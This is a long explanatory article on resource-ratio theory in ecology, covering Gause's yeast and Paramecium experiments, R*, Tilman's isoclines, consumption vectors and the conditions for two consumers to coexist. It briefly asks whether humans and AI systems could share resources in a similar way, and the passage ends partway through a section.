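# Resource-Ratio Theory: Coexistence on Two Limiting Resources, and Whether Humans and AI Could Coexist This Way

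## Competition for resources and what it means to be limited by one

Resource-ratio theory, a part of community ecology, predicts whether two species that use the same two resources can persist in the same place. The prediction depends on how much of each resource a species needs to keep its numbers steady, the proportion in which it uses the two, and how much of each the environment supplies. The theory's best-known result is that two species can coexist indefinitely if a different resource limits each of them, each draws more heavily than its rival on the resource that limits it, and the supply of the two resources is not too lopsided.

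Ecologists developed resource-ratio theory for algae in lakes and plants in fields. Two algae limited by different resources can share a lake, and humans and AI systems might be able to share a planet for the same reason. Humans need food and water, while AI systems need electricity and computer chips. These needs don't overlap directly, but growing food and making electricity and chips all take land, energy and fresh water, so humans and AI systems may still compete for those. Most of these supplies also have owners, unlike the phosphate in a lake. Both points affect how well the comparison with algae holds. Judging it requires the ecology, which starts with competition for a single resource, where the prospects for coexistence are much worse.

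### Resources, and the one that runs short

In *Resources* (1980), Tilman, the American ecologist who gave the theory its usual form, set two conditions for calling something a resource. Greater availability must raise the population's growth rate over at least some range, and the population must consume it. Nitrate in lake water meets both conditions, but warmth meets only the first, because an alga may grow faster in a warmer pond without leaving less warmth for its neighbours. "Consume" here covers more than eating. Tilman suggests, for example, that open ground may count as a resource for prairie plants that colonise disturbed soil.

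The words "over some range" are needed because too much of a resource can be harmful. LibreTexts' *Resource competition*, a chapter of an online biology textbook, describes a growth rate that is negative when the resource is scarce, rises above zero as the resource increases, levels off once the population has all it can use, and falls when there is too much. Excess nitrogen, for example, damages roots, and excess sun burns leaves. Resources seldom reach harmful levels, because a growing population keeps drawing them down.

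Most organisms need many resources at once, but usually only one, called the limiting resource, limits their growth at a given time. According to Liebig's law of the minimum, named after the nineteenth-century German chemist Justus von Liebig, a population increases until the most limiting resource prevents further growth (Macmillan, *Summary of Chapter Concepts*). Suppose the nitrate in a pond would let an alga grow at 0.5 per day, but the phosphate would let it grow at only 0.3. The alga grows at 0.3, and adding nitrate has no effect. Adding phosphate increases growth until the rate reaches 0.5, and beyond that point nitrate is the limiting resource.

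The rule applies to essential resources, meaning pairs in which more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. It does not cover nitrate and ammonium, since both supply nitrogen and a plant short of one may use the other. Even for essential resources the rule is an approximation, and resources can interact in their effects on growth, according to the same textbook summary. The early evidence for the rule was still decent. Tilman recounts that Droop proposed in 1973 that the effects of two nutrients multiply, then grew a marine alga on scarce vitamin B12 and phosphate and found that the minimum rule fitted his results better. Rhee found the same in 1978 for phosphate and nitrate in a freshwater green alga.

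### Competition with the cause left out

The older mathematics of competition has no resources in it. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra arrived at it separately in the 1920s and 1930s, and the Russian biologist G. F. Gause tested it on microbes. For the first of two species, the equation in the form used by Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence*, his book of 1934, is (with M for his maximal population):

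dN₁/dt = b₁N₁ × (M₁ − N₁ − αN₂) / M₁

Here N₁ and N₂ are the two populations, b₁ is the rate at which species 1 multiplies when nothing limits it, and M₁ is the largest population it reaches alone. The coefficient α is the number of places for species 1 that one individual of species 2 takes up. If α is zero, the two species do not compete, and if it is 1, an individual of species 2 limits species 1 as much as another member of species 1 does. Species 2 has a matching equation with a coefficient β. Gause remarked that his version contains no parameters for food consumption.

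His yeast experiments show what this leaves out. He grew brewer's yeast with a smaller yeast, which its suppliers had mislabelled as *Schizosaccharomyces kephir*, in tubes of sugary broth with little air. Growth stopped while plenty of sugar remained, because alcohol built up and killed the young buds. From the growth curves, Gause calculated that a given volume of the smaller yeast held back brewer's yeast 3.15 times as much as the same volume of brewer's yeast did. In shallow flasks, with more air, the figure fell to 1.25, though the species and the equation were the same. The difference was mostly due to alcohol. Per unit of volume, the smaller yeast produced about 2.2 times as much alcohol as brewer's yeast in the tubes and 1.25 times as much in the flasks. The alcohol ratio exactly matches the competition figure in the flasks but is lower in the tubes, where some other waste product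 probably also slowed growth.

So α in this case measured poisoning, which ecologists class as interference, and had nothing to do with food running out. Nobody could have learned that from the equation. Tilman calls the Lotka–Volterra equations "more phenomenological than mechanistic", and his example is this pair of yeasts.

Food limited growth in the experiments that made Gause famous. He fed two single-celled pond animals, *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum*, a fixed daily dose of bacteria in a salt solution where the bacteria could not multiply. Doubling the dose roughly doubled the population of each species grown alone, from 64 to 137 units of volume for *P. caudatum* and from 105 to 195 for *P. aurelia*, which is good evidence that food was the constraint. When he grew the two together, they had taken up all the food by about the fifth day, and *P. aurelia* then displaced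 *P. caudatum* completely.

Gause traced *P. aurelia*'s win to his own procedure. Every day he removed a tenth of the animals to count them, and *P. aurelia*, which multiplied faster, replaced its losses sooner. The competition coefficients could not explain the result. Gause calculated them as 1.64 and 0.61 from the food each species needed per unit of volume. Because these coefficients are reciprocals, the equations allow any mixture of the two species that eats all the food to stay unchanged indefinitely.

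Even in this case, the outcome depended on waste products as well as food. *The influence of biologically conditioned media on the growth of a mixed population* (Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov, 1934) reports that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster but *P. aurelia* was better at withstanding waste products, so either could win, depending on which ability mattered more. Gause traced the reversal to the bacterium he had used as food in the earlier experiments, whose waste held *P. caudatum* back. The experiments show convincingly that one species can eliminate another in a simple, steady environment, but they are a weaker test of why this happens than their reputation suggests.

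The competition coefficients also have a practical problem. Ballyk (1989), in *Exploitative Competition in the Chemostat for Two Perfectly Substitutable Resources*, points out that they are hard to estimate without growing the species together, which makes them of little use for predicting the outcome. A model that includes the resources uses values that can be measured in advance on each species alone. This is a considerable advantage for humans and AI systems, because nobody can run a trial of the two competing before making the prediction.

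### One resource, one survivor

A chemostat is a stirred vessel into which fresh medium flows at a constant rate while the same volume flows out, carrying some of the microbes with it. It is the natural setting for the resource version of competition, because the supply is constant and so is the rate of loss. Suppose a single resource is in short supply and call its level in the vessel R. The growth of microbes on it usually follows a curve named after the French biologist Jacques Monod, and subtracting the losses gives the net growth rate:

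net growth per day = rR/(K + R) − m

The maximum growth rate is r. The constant K is the resource level at which growth reaches half that maximum, so a consumer with a small K copes well with scarcity. The loss rate m covers death, washout and whatever else removes individuals. The population holds steady when gains equal losses, that is, when rR = m(K + R). Solving for R gives the break-even level, which ecologists write as R* and pronounce "are star":

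R* = Km/(r − m)

The formula makes sense only if r is larger than m, because a consumer that loses individuals faster than it can ever replace them has no break-even level.

Take two consumers, A and B, with the same maximum growth rate (r = 1 per day) and loss rate (m = 0.25 per day) that differ only in K. Consumer A has K = 3, so its R* is 3 × 0.25/0.75 = 1. Consumer B has K = 12, so its R* is 4. Their net growth rates per day at four resource levels are as follows.

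| Resource level R | Consumer A | Consumer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 2 | +0.15 | −0.11 |
| 4 | +0.32 | 0 |
| 10 | +0.52 | +0.20 |

A displaces B regardless of which is in the vessel first. If B starts alone, with a supply that would keep the resource at 10 if nothing consumed it, B multiplies until it has drawn the level down to 4. A few individuals of A added at that point double in a little over two days. As they multiply, they pull the level below 4, where B loses more individuals than it gains. A keeps growing until the level reaches 1, by which time B is halving every four days. If A starts first, B cannot establish itself because the level is already too low.

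The consumer with the lowest R* keeps the resource below the level the others need, so they die out. This is called competitive exclusion, and it can happen without the two consumers interacting directly. At level 10 both do well, so someone observing only that stage would see no conflict.

The consumer that grows fastest does not always win. A third consumer with r = 2 and K = 9 would outgrow A almost two to one when food is plentiful. But at a loss rate of 0.25, its R* is about 1.3, which is higher than A's, so A still starves it out. At a loss rate of 0.5, the two tie, each with an R* of 3. At 0.75, the third consumer's R* is 5.4 and A's is 9, so the third consumer wins. Because R* depends on the loss rate, a harsher environment can change the winner even if both consumers feed exactly as before.

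LibreTexts describes measuring R* by planting 20 pots of nutrient-free soil, giving each a different dose of nitrogen, and finding the dose at which the plants just survive. The same chapter connects R* to the older population equations. If we assume for simplicity that growth is proportional to the resource in excess of R*, and that each individual holds a fixed amount of the resource while alive, the population follows the familiar curve that levels off at a maximum. That maximum equals the total resource in the environment in excess of R*, divided by the amount each individual holds. Gause had treated the maximum as a single number for each species, but it depends on the supply of the resource, how much the species needs to survive, and how much each individual uses.

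### Why two consumers need two limiting resources

A and B can coexist at a steady state only if both have zero net growth at the same time. A's net growth is zero only when the resource level is 1, and B's only when it is 4. The resource in the vessel cannot be at both levels at once, so A and B cannot coexist. Two consumers with exactly equal R* values could, but even the slightest difference in R* would prevent it.

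Armstrong and McGehee (1980), in *Competitive Exclusion*, credit Volterra with apparently the first mathematical model of the point, in 1928. They note that later authors extended it, including Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins, who argued in 1964 that n species cannot coexist on fewer than n resources. The argument above covers only populations that settle at constant numbers.

A second limiting resource removes the obstacle to coexistence because its level can also adjust. Consumer A's population can stabilize where one resource limits it, and B's where the other does. The second resource must limit at least one of them. If nitrate limits both, spare phosphate makes no difference. Even with two limiting resources, coexistence isn't guaranteed, because a consumer with the lower R* for both still drives the other out.

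Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence*, a textbook figure based on data from Gause's cultures, shows *P. caudatum* dying out when grown with *P. aurelia* but surviving with a third species, *P. bursaria*. *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* both ate mainly floating bacteria, while *P. bursaria* ate mainly yeast.

### How the two-resource theory came about

It took until about 1980 to turn this arithmetic into a usable theory of two resources. MacArthur had done much to put resources into models of competition, but according to Tilman, he warned in 1972 that models which spell out the mechanism would lose the generality of the Lotka–Volterra equations, because every species gets and uses its food in its own way and would need its own model.

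Economists draw curves through combinations of goods that a shopper values equally. In the early 1970s, Rapport and Covich brought this kind of curve into ecology, where it connects combinations of two resources that give a population the same growth rate. The curve's shape shows whether the two resources are essential, interchangeable or something in between, and a few shapes cover many species.

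In 1975, León and Tumpson used this classification to work out when two competitors for two resources settle into a stable balance. They covered both essential and interchangeable resources, and Ballyk thinks they were the first to model competition for the interchangeable kind. They assumed that a consumer's intake of each resource rises with the level of that resource and does not depend on the level of the other. In 1980, Tilman extended their condition to any pair of resources and turned the algebra into a diagram. His 1982 book, *Resource Competition and Community Structure*, addressed the larger question of why there are so many kinds of plants and animals.

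Drawing the diagram for two competitors requires four pieces of information: how each one's growth responds to the resources, how fast each loses individuals, in what proportion each consumes the two resources, and how fast the environment renews them. R* already combines growth and losses. Consumption and supply have played almost no part so far because, with one resource, they affect the winner's numbers but not which consumer wins, as long as there is enough of the resource to live on. With two resources, they also affect which consumer wins.

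## One consumer and two resources: isoclines, consumption vectors and supply points

Tilman's diagram plots the level of resource 1 on the horizontal axis and the level of resource 2 on the vertical axis, so each point represents one state of the environment. A line separates the states in which the consumer population grows from those in which it shrinks, an arrow shows what the consumer uses up, and a single point represents the environment's supply. Together, these determine where the resource levels settle and which resource limits the consumer.

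### The equations behind the diagram

Tilman began with one equation for the consumers and one for the resources. For consumer i and resource j they are:

(1/Nᵢ) × dNᵢ/dt = fᵢ(R₁, R₂) − mᵢ

dRⱼ/dt = gⱼ(Rⱼ) − Σᵢ Nᵢ × fᵢ(R₁, R₂) × hᵢⱼ

In the first equation, fᵢ is the rate at which an individual of consumer i reproduces when the resources are at levels R₁ and R₂, and mᵢ is the loss rate. In the second, gⱼ is the rate at which the environment supplies resource j, and the sum after the minus sign is the total rate at which consumers take it. Each consumer's share of that total is its number of individuals times fᵢ times hᵢⱼ, the amount of resource j that goes into a new individual.

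Consumption in this model depends on births. That suits algae better than people, who eat every day whether or not they have children. The difference does not change where the resource levels settle. In a steady population births equal losses, so each individual consumes m × h units of a resource per day, and for people one could replace m × h with daily intake.

Tilman built two assumptions into these equations. The first is that consumers affect each other only through the resources. No population size appears in fᵢ, so crowding, poisoning and fighting, within or between species, have no effect on growth. Gause's yeasts break this assumption because they slowed each other's growth with alcohol. The second is that the supply of one resource does not depend on the level of the other. This is a safe assumption for nitrate and phosphate that flow into a vessel from a reservoir. Tilman warned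 that it may fail when the resources are organisms that interact, such as two prey species that compete for the same grass. It may also fail for food and electricity, since producing either takes land, energy and water.

### The isocline for two essential resources

Consumer A, from the single-resource example, has a maximum growth rate r of 1 per day, a loss rate m of 0.25 per day and K = 3. Suppose it also needs a second, essential resource, and copes less well when that one is scarce, with K₂ = 12. Its reproduction rate is then:

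f(R₁, R₂) = min[rR₁/(K₁ + R₁), rR₂/(K₂ + R₂)]

"Min" means the smaller of the two terms. Each term is the Monod curve for one resource, and taking the smaller applies Liebig's law. *A graphical theory of competition on spatial resource gradients* (Ryabov and Blasius, 2011) uses the same form for algae that need light and a nutrient.

The zero net growth isocline, or ZNGI, is the set of points where reproduction balances losses, so that f = m. Since f is the smaller of two terms, it equals 0.25 only if one term is 0.25 and the other is at least that large. The first term equals 0.25 when resource 1 is at A's R*, which is 1. The same formula gives A an R* of 12 × 0.25/0.75 = 4 for resource 2. The ZNGI is therefore an L with its corner at (1, 4). On the arm that runs vertically upwards from the corner, resource 1 is at its break-even level and there is enough of resource 2. On the arm that runs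 horizontally to the right, the roles of the resources are exchanged.

A grows above and to the right of the L, where it has more than 1 unit of resource 1 and more than 4 units of resource 2. It shrinks below or to the left of the L. At (10, 10), for example, resource 1 would allow reproduction at 0.77 per day and resource 2 at 0.45. A reproduces at the lower rate, 0.45, and loses 0.25, for a net growth rate of 0.20 per day.

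The two terms are equal along the straight line R₂ = 4R₁, which runs from the origin through the corner. Above this line resource 1 limits A's growth, and below it resource 2 does. With other growth curves the line may bend.

The sharp corner comes from assuming that the resources do not interact. If a shortage of one makes a shortage of the other worse, the corner becomes rounded. Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, write both cases with one formula for the reproduction rate:

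f = [(c₁R₁)ⁿ + (c₂R₂)ⁿ]^(1/n)

Here c₁ and c₂ measure how much a unit of each resource contributes to growth, and n is negative. If n = −2 and both resources are at their individual break-even levels, the consumer reproduces at only about 71% of the rate it needs, so it requires somewhat more of at least one resource. As n becomes more negative, growth depends increasingly on the scarcer resource alone, and the isocline approaches a right angle again. Tilman uses the right angle throughout because the evidence on algae favours it, and he cites earlier work by Taylor and Williams that found the distinction had little ecological importance.

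### What a higher loss rate does

Each reproduction rate has its own L-shaped line. For A, the line for 0.4 per day has its corner at (2, 8), and the line for 0.5 per day has its corner at (3, 12). The ZNGI is the line where the reproduction rate equals the loss rate. If losses rise from 0.25 to 0.5 per day, A needs three times as much of each resource to keep its population steady. At a loss rate of 0.75 per day the corner is at (9, 36), and as losses approach the maximum growth rate of 1, both of its coordinates increase without limit.

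A's corner moves outwards along the line R₂ = 4R₁ because its maximum growth rate, r, is the same on both resources. If a consumer's maximum growth rate differed between the two, one requirement would rise faster than the other.

In a chemostat, losses come from the outflow, but diluting a culture is not quite the same as raising the death rate. Earlier experiments, according to *Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition*, found that dilution can also change the oxygen and phosphate in the culture. For algae in the open sea, grazing animals cause much of the loss, so *Can Top-Down Controls Expand the Ecological Niche of Marine N2 Fixers?* makes R* depend on both grazing pressure and the alga's physiology.

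Losses can even have their own axis. Guariento, Meirelles-Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Defense–competition trade-offs shape prey eco-evolutionary dynamics across environmental gradients*, replace the second resource with the number of predators. The prey's ZNGI slopes upwards because prey need more food to break even when there are more predators. Well-defended prey have a steeper line than poorly defended prey because each extra predator adds less to the food they need.

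### Resources that can replace each other

The isocline is L-shaped only for essential resources. Tilman classified pairs of resources by the shape of the isocline, especially whether it reaches the axes. If it touches an axis, the consumer can live on one resource alone.

Two resources are substitutable if either will do on its own. The simplest case is perfect substitution, in which a unit of one is always worth a fixed amount of the other. Bread and potatoes are close to this for somebody who is short of nothing but calories. Let each unit of resource 1 add 0.1 per day to the reproduction rate and each unit of resource 2 add 0.05, with a loss rate of 0.2. The population holds steady when

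0.1R₁ + 0.05R₂ = 0.2, or R₂ = 4 − 2R₁

This is a straight line from 2 on the horizontal axis to 4 on the vertical one. De Boer (2019), in *Tilman diagrams*, derives the general version the same way. The line's ends are the R* values for each resource alone, and its slope is the rate at which one resource replaces the other. Tilman doubted that many foods are perfectly substitutable, because they are nutritionally complex, but he thought the straight line was often a useful approximation.

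Foods eaten together often provide more or less nutrition than the same foods eaten separately. Beans are rich in lysine, an amino acid that rice lacks, and rice has the sulphur-containing amino acids that are scarce in beans. According to nutritional work that Tilman cites, eating certain beans with rice can raise the total usable protein by 40%. If a person could get enough protein from 10 units of either food alone, 5 units of each would be enough without this gain, and about 3.6 of each would be enough with it. The isocline therefore bows in towards the origin, and Tilman calls such resources complementary. The gain depends on eating the two foods within a short time of each other.

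Antagonistic resources have an isocline that bows outwards, because a mixed diet is worse than the average of the two pure ones. Tilman's example is a seed-eating beetle. Two unusual amino acids found in seeds had no significant effect on its growth when it ate them separately, but did when it ate them together. If two kinds of seed each contained one of these amino acids, the beetle would do better to eat only one kind.

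Switching is the extreme case. At any moment the consumer uses only the resource that gives it the higher growth rate, so the formula takes the larger term instead of the smaller:

f(R₁, R₂) = max[rR₁/(K₁ + R₁), rR₂/(K₂ + R₂)]

If A were a switching consumer with the same numbers, it would hold steady with 1 unit of resource 1 and up to 4 of resource 2, or with 4 units of resource 2 and up to 1 of resource 1. The isocline's corner would still be at (1, 4), but its arms would run back to the axes and enclose a rectangle. A would grow anywhere outside this rectangle, because it would now need enough of just one resource rather than both.

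Individual bumblebees behave in roughly this way, concentrating on one kind of flower and switching when another is more rewarding. Some bacteria use up one sugar before starting on the next because each sugar requires different enzymes. Distance can have the same result. An animal can only be in one patch at a time, so if two equally nourishing foods grow in separate patches, it should feed in the better patch until it has depleted it. The class of a pair of resources therefore depends on how the consumer forages and how the resources are distributed, as well as on nutrition.

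In the remaining class, which Tilman calls hemi-essential, one resource can meet all of the consumer's needs alone and the other can only supplement it. Seeds and fruit are an example for many plant-eating animals. Seeds provide protein and calories, while many fruits provide calories but lack some of the amino acids needed to reproduce. Suppose an animal needs at least 2 units of seeds for the protein and 4 units for the calories, and that a unit of fruit has half the calories of a unit of seeds. With no fruit, it needs 4 units of seeds. Every 2 units of fruit replace one unit of seeds until the animal is eating 2 units of seeds and 4 of fruit. More fruit doesn't help after that, because the animal still needs those 2 units of seeds for protein. With fruit on the horizontal axis, the isocline starts on the seed axis at 4, slopes down to 2, and then runs flat without ever reaching the fruit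 axis.

The formula from Cui and colleagues gives most of these shapes when n is positive. The isocline is straight when n is 1, bows inwards when n is between 0 and 1, and bows outwards when n is above 1. As n grows very large, only the larger term counts, which is the switching case.

Tilman expected plants to face mostly essential resources, because they take up nitrogen, phosphorus and other elements separately. Animals get many nutrients in a single food, so their foods are more likely to be substitutable or hemi-essential. The distinction also depends on how broadly one defines the resource. For example, rice and beans can partly replace each other, but neither can replace drinking water.

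### The supply point

The ZNGI shows which resource levels A can live on, but not which levels it will face. Those depend partly on the environment. Tilman assumed that it supplies each resource at the rate

g(R) = a(S − R)

S is the level at which the resource would settle with no consumers present, and a is the fraction of the gap between S and the current level, R, that the environment makes up per day at the current rate. In a chemostat, which works exactly this way, a is 0.25 if the flow replaces a quarter of the liquid each day. The inflow adds aS units of the resource per day and the outflow removes aR, so the net supply is a(S − R). When S is 12 and the vessel holds 4 units, the net supply is 0.25 × 8 = 2 units per day, and it falls to zero when the vessel holds 12.

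The supply point has coordinates S₁ and S₂ and lies in the same diagram as the ZNGI. At any other point, supply changes the two resource levels by a(S₁ − R₁) and a(S₂ − R₂) per day. Because a is the same for both resources, these changes form a vector that points straight at the supply point and gets longer the farther the resource levels are from it.

A supply point gives the resource levels an environment would have if nothing consumed them, not how quickly they renew. Two lakes can both have supply points at (12, 12) even if one renews its nutrients twice as fast. A will leave both lakes with the same resource levels, but the faster one will support twice as many individuals, as the arithmetic below shows.

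### The consumption vector

The environment moves the resource levels towards the supply point, while the consumer lowers them. Suppose each new individual of A takes 1 unit of resource 1 and 3 units of resource 2. The consumption vector is then an arrow that points 3 units down for every 1 unit to the left. The consumer species determines the arrow's direction, and its length depends on how many individuals there are and how fast they reproduce. Several more recent authors call it the impact vector.

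A keeps using resource 1 even when only resource 2 limits its growth, because a cell needs both to build another cell. *The Minimum Environmental Perturbation Principle* (2019) considers a version of the model in which each species depletes only its limiting resource. This would make the mathematics neater, but the paper rejects it as biologically unreasonable for the same reason.

Tilman assumed that a consumer uses two essential resources in the proportion it needs for growth, which he read off the line through the corners of its L-shaped isoclines. Using more of one resource than that would not speed up current growth and might put the consumer at a disadvantage. He allowed for exceptions, such as when supplies fluctuate or when taking the excess harms a competitor. For A, this rule would give a ratio of 1 to 4.

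The worked example uses 1 to 3 instead, following Cui and colleagues. They set the proportion by what the organism's body contains, regardless of resource levels in the environment or the shape of the isocline. This seems the safer assumption, because R* depends on how well the consumer captures a resource when it is scarce, while the consumption vector depends on how much of the resource goes into each individual. An alga might contain a lot of phosphorus and still be very good at extracting the last traces of phosphate from the water.

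Other classes of resource have different arrows. An animal that eats two substitutable foods in proportion to how often it finds them has an arrow that points at the origin. A switching consumer's arrow is parallel to one axis at any given moment. Some microbes add to one of the resources. Nitrogen-fixing plankton can get nitrogen from dissolved gas, and they take phosphorus from the water and release extra nitrogen into it. According to *Can Top-Down Controls Expand the Ecological Niche of Marine N2 Fixers?*, their arrow in the standard diagram points only towards lower phosphorus.

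### Where the resource levels settle

Two conditions hold when everything has stopped changing. The population is steady, so the resource levels lie on the ZNGI. The resource levels are steady too, so supply equals use for each resource. Since each individual reproduces at rate m in a steady population, this means:

a(S₁ − R₁) = N × m × h₁

a(S₂ − R₂) = N × m × h₂

Dividing the second equation by the first removes a, N and m:

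(S₂ − R₂)/(S₁ − R₁) = h₂/h₁

The left side is the slope of the line between the settled levels and the supply point, and the right side is the slope of the consumption vector. So the settled levels must lie on a line that starts at the supply point and runs parallel to the consumption vector. They must also lie on the ZNGI, so they are at the point where the two cross.

Ryabov and Blasius describe this as a movement in which a growing population depletes the resources and shifts their levels along the consumption vector until they reach the ZNGI. The levels do follow this line if a few individuals arrive in an untouched environment. Each resource then falls below its level at the supply point, which leaves a gap. A lowers resource 2 by three units for every unit of resource 1, and the supply refills both gaps at the same relative rate, so the ratio of the two gaps stays at three. If the levels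 fell below the ZNGI, the population would shrink and the resources would recover.

Suppose A grows in a chemostat with a supply point of (12, 12), where the flow replaces a quarter of the liquid each day. Outflow is the only cause of loss, so a and m are both 0.25. From (12, 12), the line with a slope of 3 falls by 8 units before resource 2 reaches its break-even level of 4. Meanwhile, resource 1 falls by 8/3 units to 9.33, still far above its break-even level of 1. The line therefore meets the horizontal arm of the L, and resource 2 limits A.

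When a = m, the second equation gives a population size of N = (S₂ − R₂)/h₂ = 8/3, or about 2.67 individuals. (The unit could be thousands per litre, so N need not be a whole number.) At this size A uses 2.67 × 0.25 × 3 = 2 units of resource 2 per day, which equals the supply when its level is 4. A also uses 0.67 units of resource 1 per day, which matches the supply of that resource.

If a and m differ, the population is a/m times as large as when they are equal, but the resource levels are the same. A lake that renews its nutrients twice as fast therefore holds twice as many individuals at the same concentration of free nutrients.

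### When the other resource limits A

The line through the corner of the L with a slope of 3, S₂ = 3S₁ + 1, divides the supply points at which resource 1 ends up limiting A from those at which resource 2 does. Supply points above the line lead to the vertical arm, where resource 1 is limiting. For example, at the supply point (2, 12), resource 1 can fall by only 1 unit before it reaches its break-even level, so A settles at one individual and leaves the resources at (1, 9).

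The results for several supply points are as follows, with a and m both still at 0.25.

| Supply point | Levels A leaves behind | Individuals | Limiting resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 12) | (9.33, 4) | 2.67 | 2 |
| (24, 12) | (21.33, 4) | 2.67 | 2 |
| (12, 24) | (5.33, 4) | 6.67 | 2 |
| (3.67, 12) | (1, 4) | 2.67 | Both |
| (2, 12) | (1, 9) | 1 | 1 |
| (12, 3) | (12, 3) | 0 | A dies out |

Doubling the supply level of resource 1 from 12 to 24 adds no individuals, while doubling the supply level of resource 2 multiplies the population by 2.5. The population more than doubles because the 4 units of resource 2 that A cannot use stay the same. The supply level of resource 1 can fall from 12 to 3.67 without reducing the population, but below that, each further unit lost reduces it by one individual.

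The supply point in the last row lies inside the ZNGI. Resource 1 is plentiful, but even before anything consumes resource 2, there is less of it than A needs, so any individuals introduced there die out.

The resource that limits A at first may not limit it at equilibrium. At a supply point of (3, 11), resource 1 would allow reproduction at 0.50 per day and resource 2 at 0.48, so resource 2 slightly limits a newly arrived population. But A then depletes resource 1 faster relative to its needs, and resource levels settle at (1, 5), where resource 1 is limiting. Under Tilman's assumption that consumption matches requirements, A's limiting resource could not change in this way, because the dividing line would have a slope of 4 and coincide with the line on which both resources limit growth equally.

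The diagram also shows how a higher loss rate affects population size. If the flow rises to 0.4 per day, the corner of the L moves to (2, 8). With the supply point at (12, 12), the resources then settle at (10.67, 8) and support 1.33 individuals of A, half as many as before. At 0.5 per day, the supply point lies on the ZNGI and A washes out. If predators raised the loss rate to 0.4 while the flow stayed at 0.25, the resources would again settle at (10.67, 8), but there would be only 0.83 individuals because the resources would still be supplied at the slower rate.

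A switching consumer with the same break-even levels leaves much less behind. From (12, 12), it first uses resource 1, which gives the higher growth rate. Once the two resources give equal growth rates, it alternates between them until it reaches the corner, (1, 4). It ends at this corner from every supply point with more than 1 unit of resource 1 and more than 4 of resource 2. A consumer of essential resources usually leaves some of one resource unused because it lacks the other, but a switching consumer does not.

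### Other kinds of supply

The supply rule a(S − R) fits nutrients that arrive from outside. Grass and prey animals reproduce instead, so their supply depends on how many are left. Cui and colleagues use a standard growth curve for these, which one can write as bR(C − R), where C is the level the resource reaches when nothing eats it. If N consumers eat the resource at a rate of cNR, then at a steady state

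bR(C − R) = cNR

Dividing both sides by R leaves b(C − R) = cN. The left side has the same form as the chemostat rule, with C in place of S, so the diagram still works once we adjust the consumption vector in the same way. Guariento and colleagues make this adjustment for their food supply. However, a living resource does not come back once consumers have eaten it to zero, whereas a chemostat refills from zero.

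Unequal renewal rates make the drawing harder to use. As de Boer notes, the supply pushes the levels straight towards the supply point only if both resources renew on the same time scale. Suppose resource 1 renews at half the rate of resource 2, at 0.125 per day instead of 0.25. From (12, 12), A still settles at 2.67 individuals with resource 2 at 4. The population still uses 0.67 units of resource 1 per day, but the slower supply matches that use only when resource 1 is down to 6.67. The line from there to the supply point has a slope of 1.5, so a line drawn parallel to the consumption vector would miss the supply point. In such cases one has to calculate the supply at each point on the ZNGI and find where it is equal and opposite to the population's consumption.

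## Two consumers: the conditions for stable coexistence

When only resource 1 mattered, consumer B lost to consumer A because B needed 4 units to break even and A needed 1. B has a better chance if a second resource also matters and B copes better than A when it is scarce. Suppose B has the same maximum growth rate (1 per day) and loss rate (0.25 per day) as A, but its K is 12 for resource 1 and 3 for resource 2, the reverse of A's values.

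| | Consumer A | Consumer B |
|---|---|---|
| Resource 1 needed to break even | 1 | 4 |
| Resource 2 needed to break even | 4 | 1 |
| Resource 1 used per new individual | 1 | 3 |
| Resource 2 used per new individual | 3 | 1 |

A and B can coexist stably if their isoclines cross, if each uses relatively more of the resource that limits it more, and if the supply point lies in a certain wedge of the diagram. In the calculations below, resources renew and consumers are lost at the same rate, 0.25 per day.

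### The isoclines must cross

A's isocline is an L with its corner at (1, 4), and B's is an L with its corner at (4, 1). The horizontal arm of A's isocline meets the vertical arm of B's at (4, 4), the only point where both consumers have zero net growth. Resource 2 limits A there and resource 1 limits B, and each consumer has four times as much of the other resource as it needs.

If two L-shaped isoclines don't cross or touch, one lies entirely nearer the origin. The consumer with that isocline has the lower R* for both resources, so it wins wherever either could live. The isoclines therefore cross only if there is a trade-off, in which the consumer that copes better with a shortage of one resource copes worse with a shortage of the other. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* generalises this to n species, which can coexist on n essential resources if each has the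 lowest R* for one of them and consumption and supply are also suitable.

### Each must use more of what limits it

Suppose the resources are at (4, 4), with two individuals each of A and B, and a few more individuals of A arrive. They lower resource 2 three times as much as resource 1. Since A is short of resource 2, its growth slows more than B's, and its numbers fall back.

Now suppose A and B swap consumption vectors but keep their isoclines. The extra individuals of A lower resource 1 three times as much as resource 2, which hurts B more than A. As B declines, it leaves more of resource 2, which A needs, so the initial disturbance grows.

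Tilman's condition is that, relative to the other species, each species must consume proportionately more of the resource that more limits its own growth. A can meet this condition even if it uses more units of resource 1 than of resource 2, a comparison that would mean little if one were measured in litres and the other in grams. For example, A could use 2 units of resource 1 for every unit of resource 2, because B uses 3 units of resource 1 for every unit of resource 2.

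L-shaped isoclines make it clear which resource limits each consumer where they cross. If the isoclines are curved, both resources may affect a consumer's growth at once, so one has to compare how much a small increase in each would raise its growth rate. *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness* makes this comparison for pairs of species, using values measured on each species grown alone.

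Tilman supported the condition with a local stability analysis, which determines whether a system returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance. The system has four variables, the two populations and the two resource levels, and a four-by-four matrix describes how each variable affects its own rate of change and those of the others. The equilibrium is stable if all the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts, which means that small disturbances shrink over time.

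The consumption condition is necessary for every class of resource. Tilman also assumed that a consumer's use of each resource changes only slightly when resource levels change slightly, because he could not otherwise prove one of the inequalities he needed, which filled several pages. He allowed that a weaker assumption might be enough. Essential resources satisfy the stronger assumption automatically, because a consumer uses them in the same proportion everywhere near the crossing.

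The analysis is short for A and B. Because the renewal and loss rates are equal, the total of each resource, including what the consumers contain, approaches its supply level at 0.25 per day regardless of what the consumers do. That accounts for two of the four eigenvalues. For the other two, let x be a small excess of A above two individuals and y a small excess of B, with the totals at their supply levels. At the crossing, an extra unit of the limiting resource would raise reproduction by about 0.047 per day, or 0.094 for two individuals together, so

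dx/dt = −0.094(3x + y)

dy/dt = −0.094(x + 3y)

If both populations start too large by the same amount, the excess shrinks at 0.38 per day. If A is too numerous and B too scarce by the same amount, the imbalance shrinks at 0.19 per day, so it halves in just under four days. Swapping the consumption vectors swaps the 3s and 1s inside the brackets. An equal excess still shrinks at 0.38 per day, but an imbalance between A and B now grows at 0.19 per day.

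### The supply point must lie in the wedge

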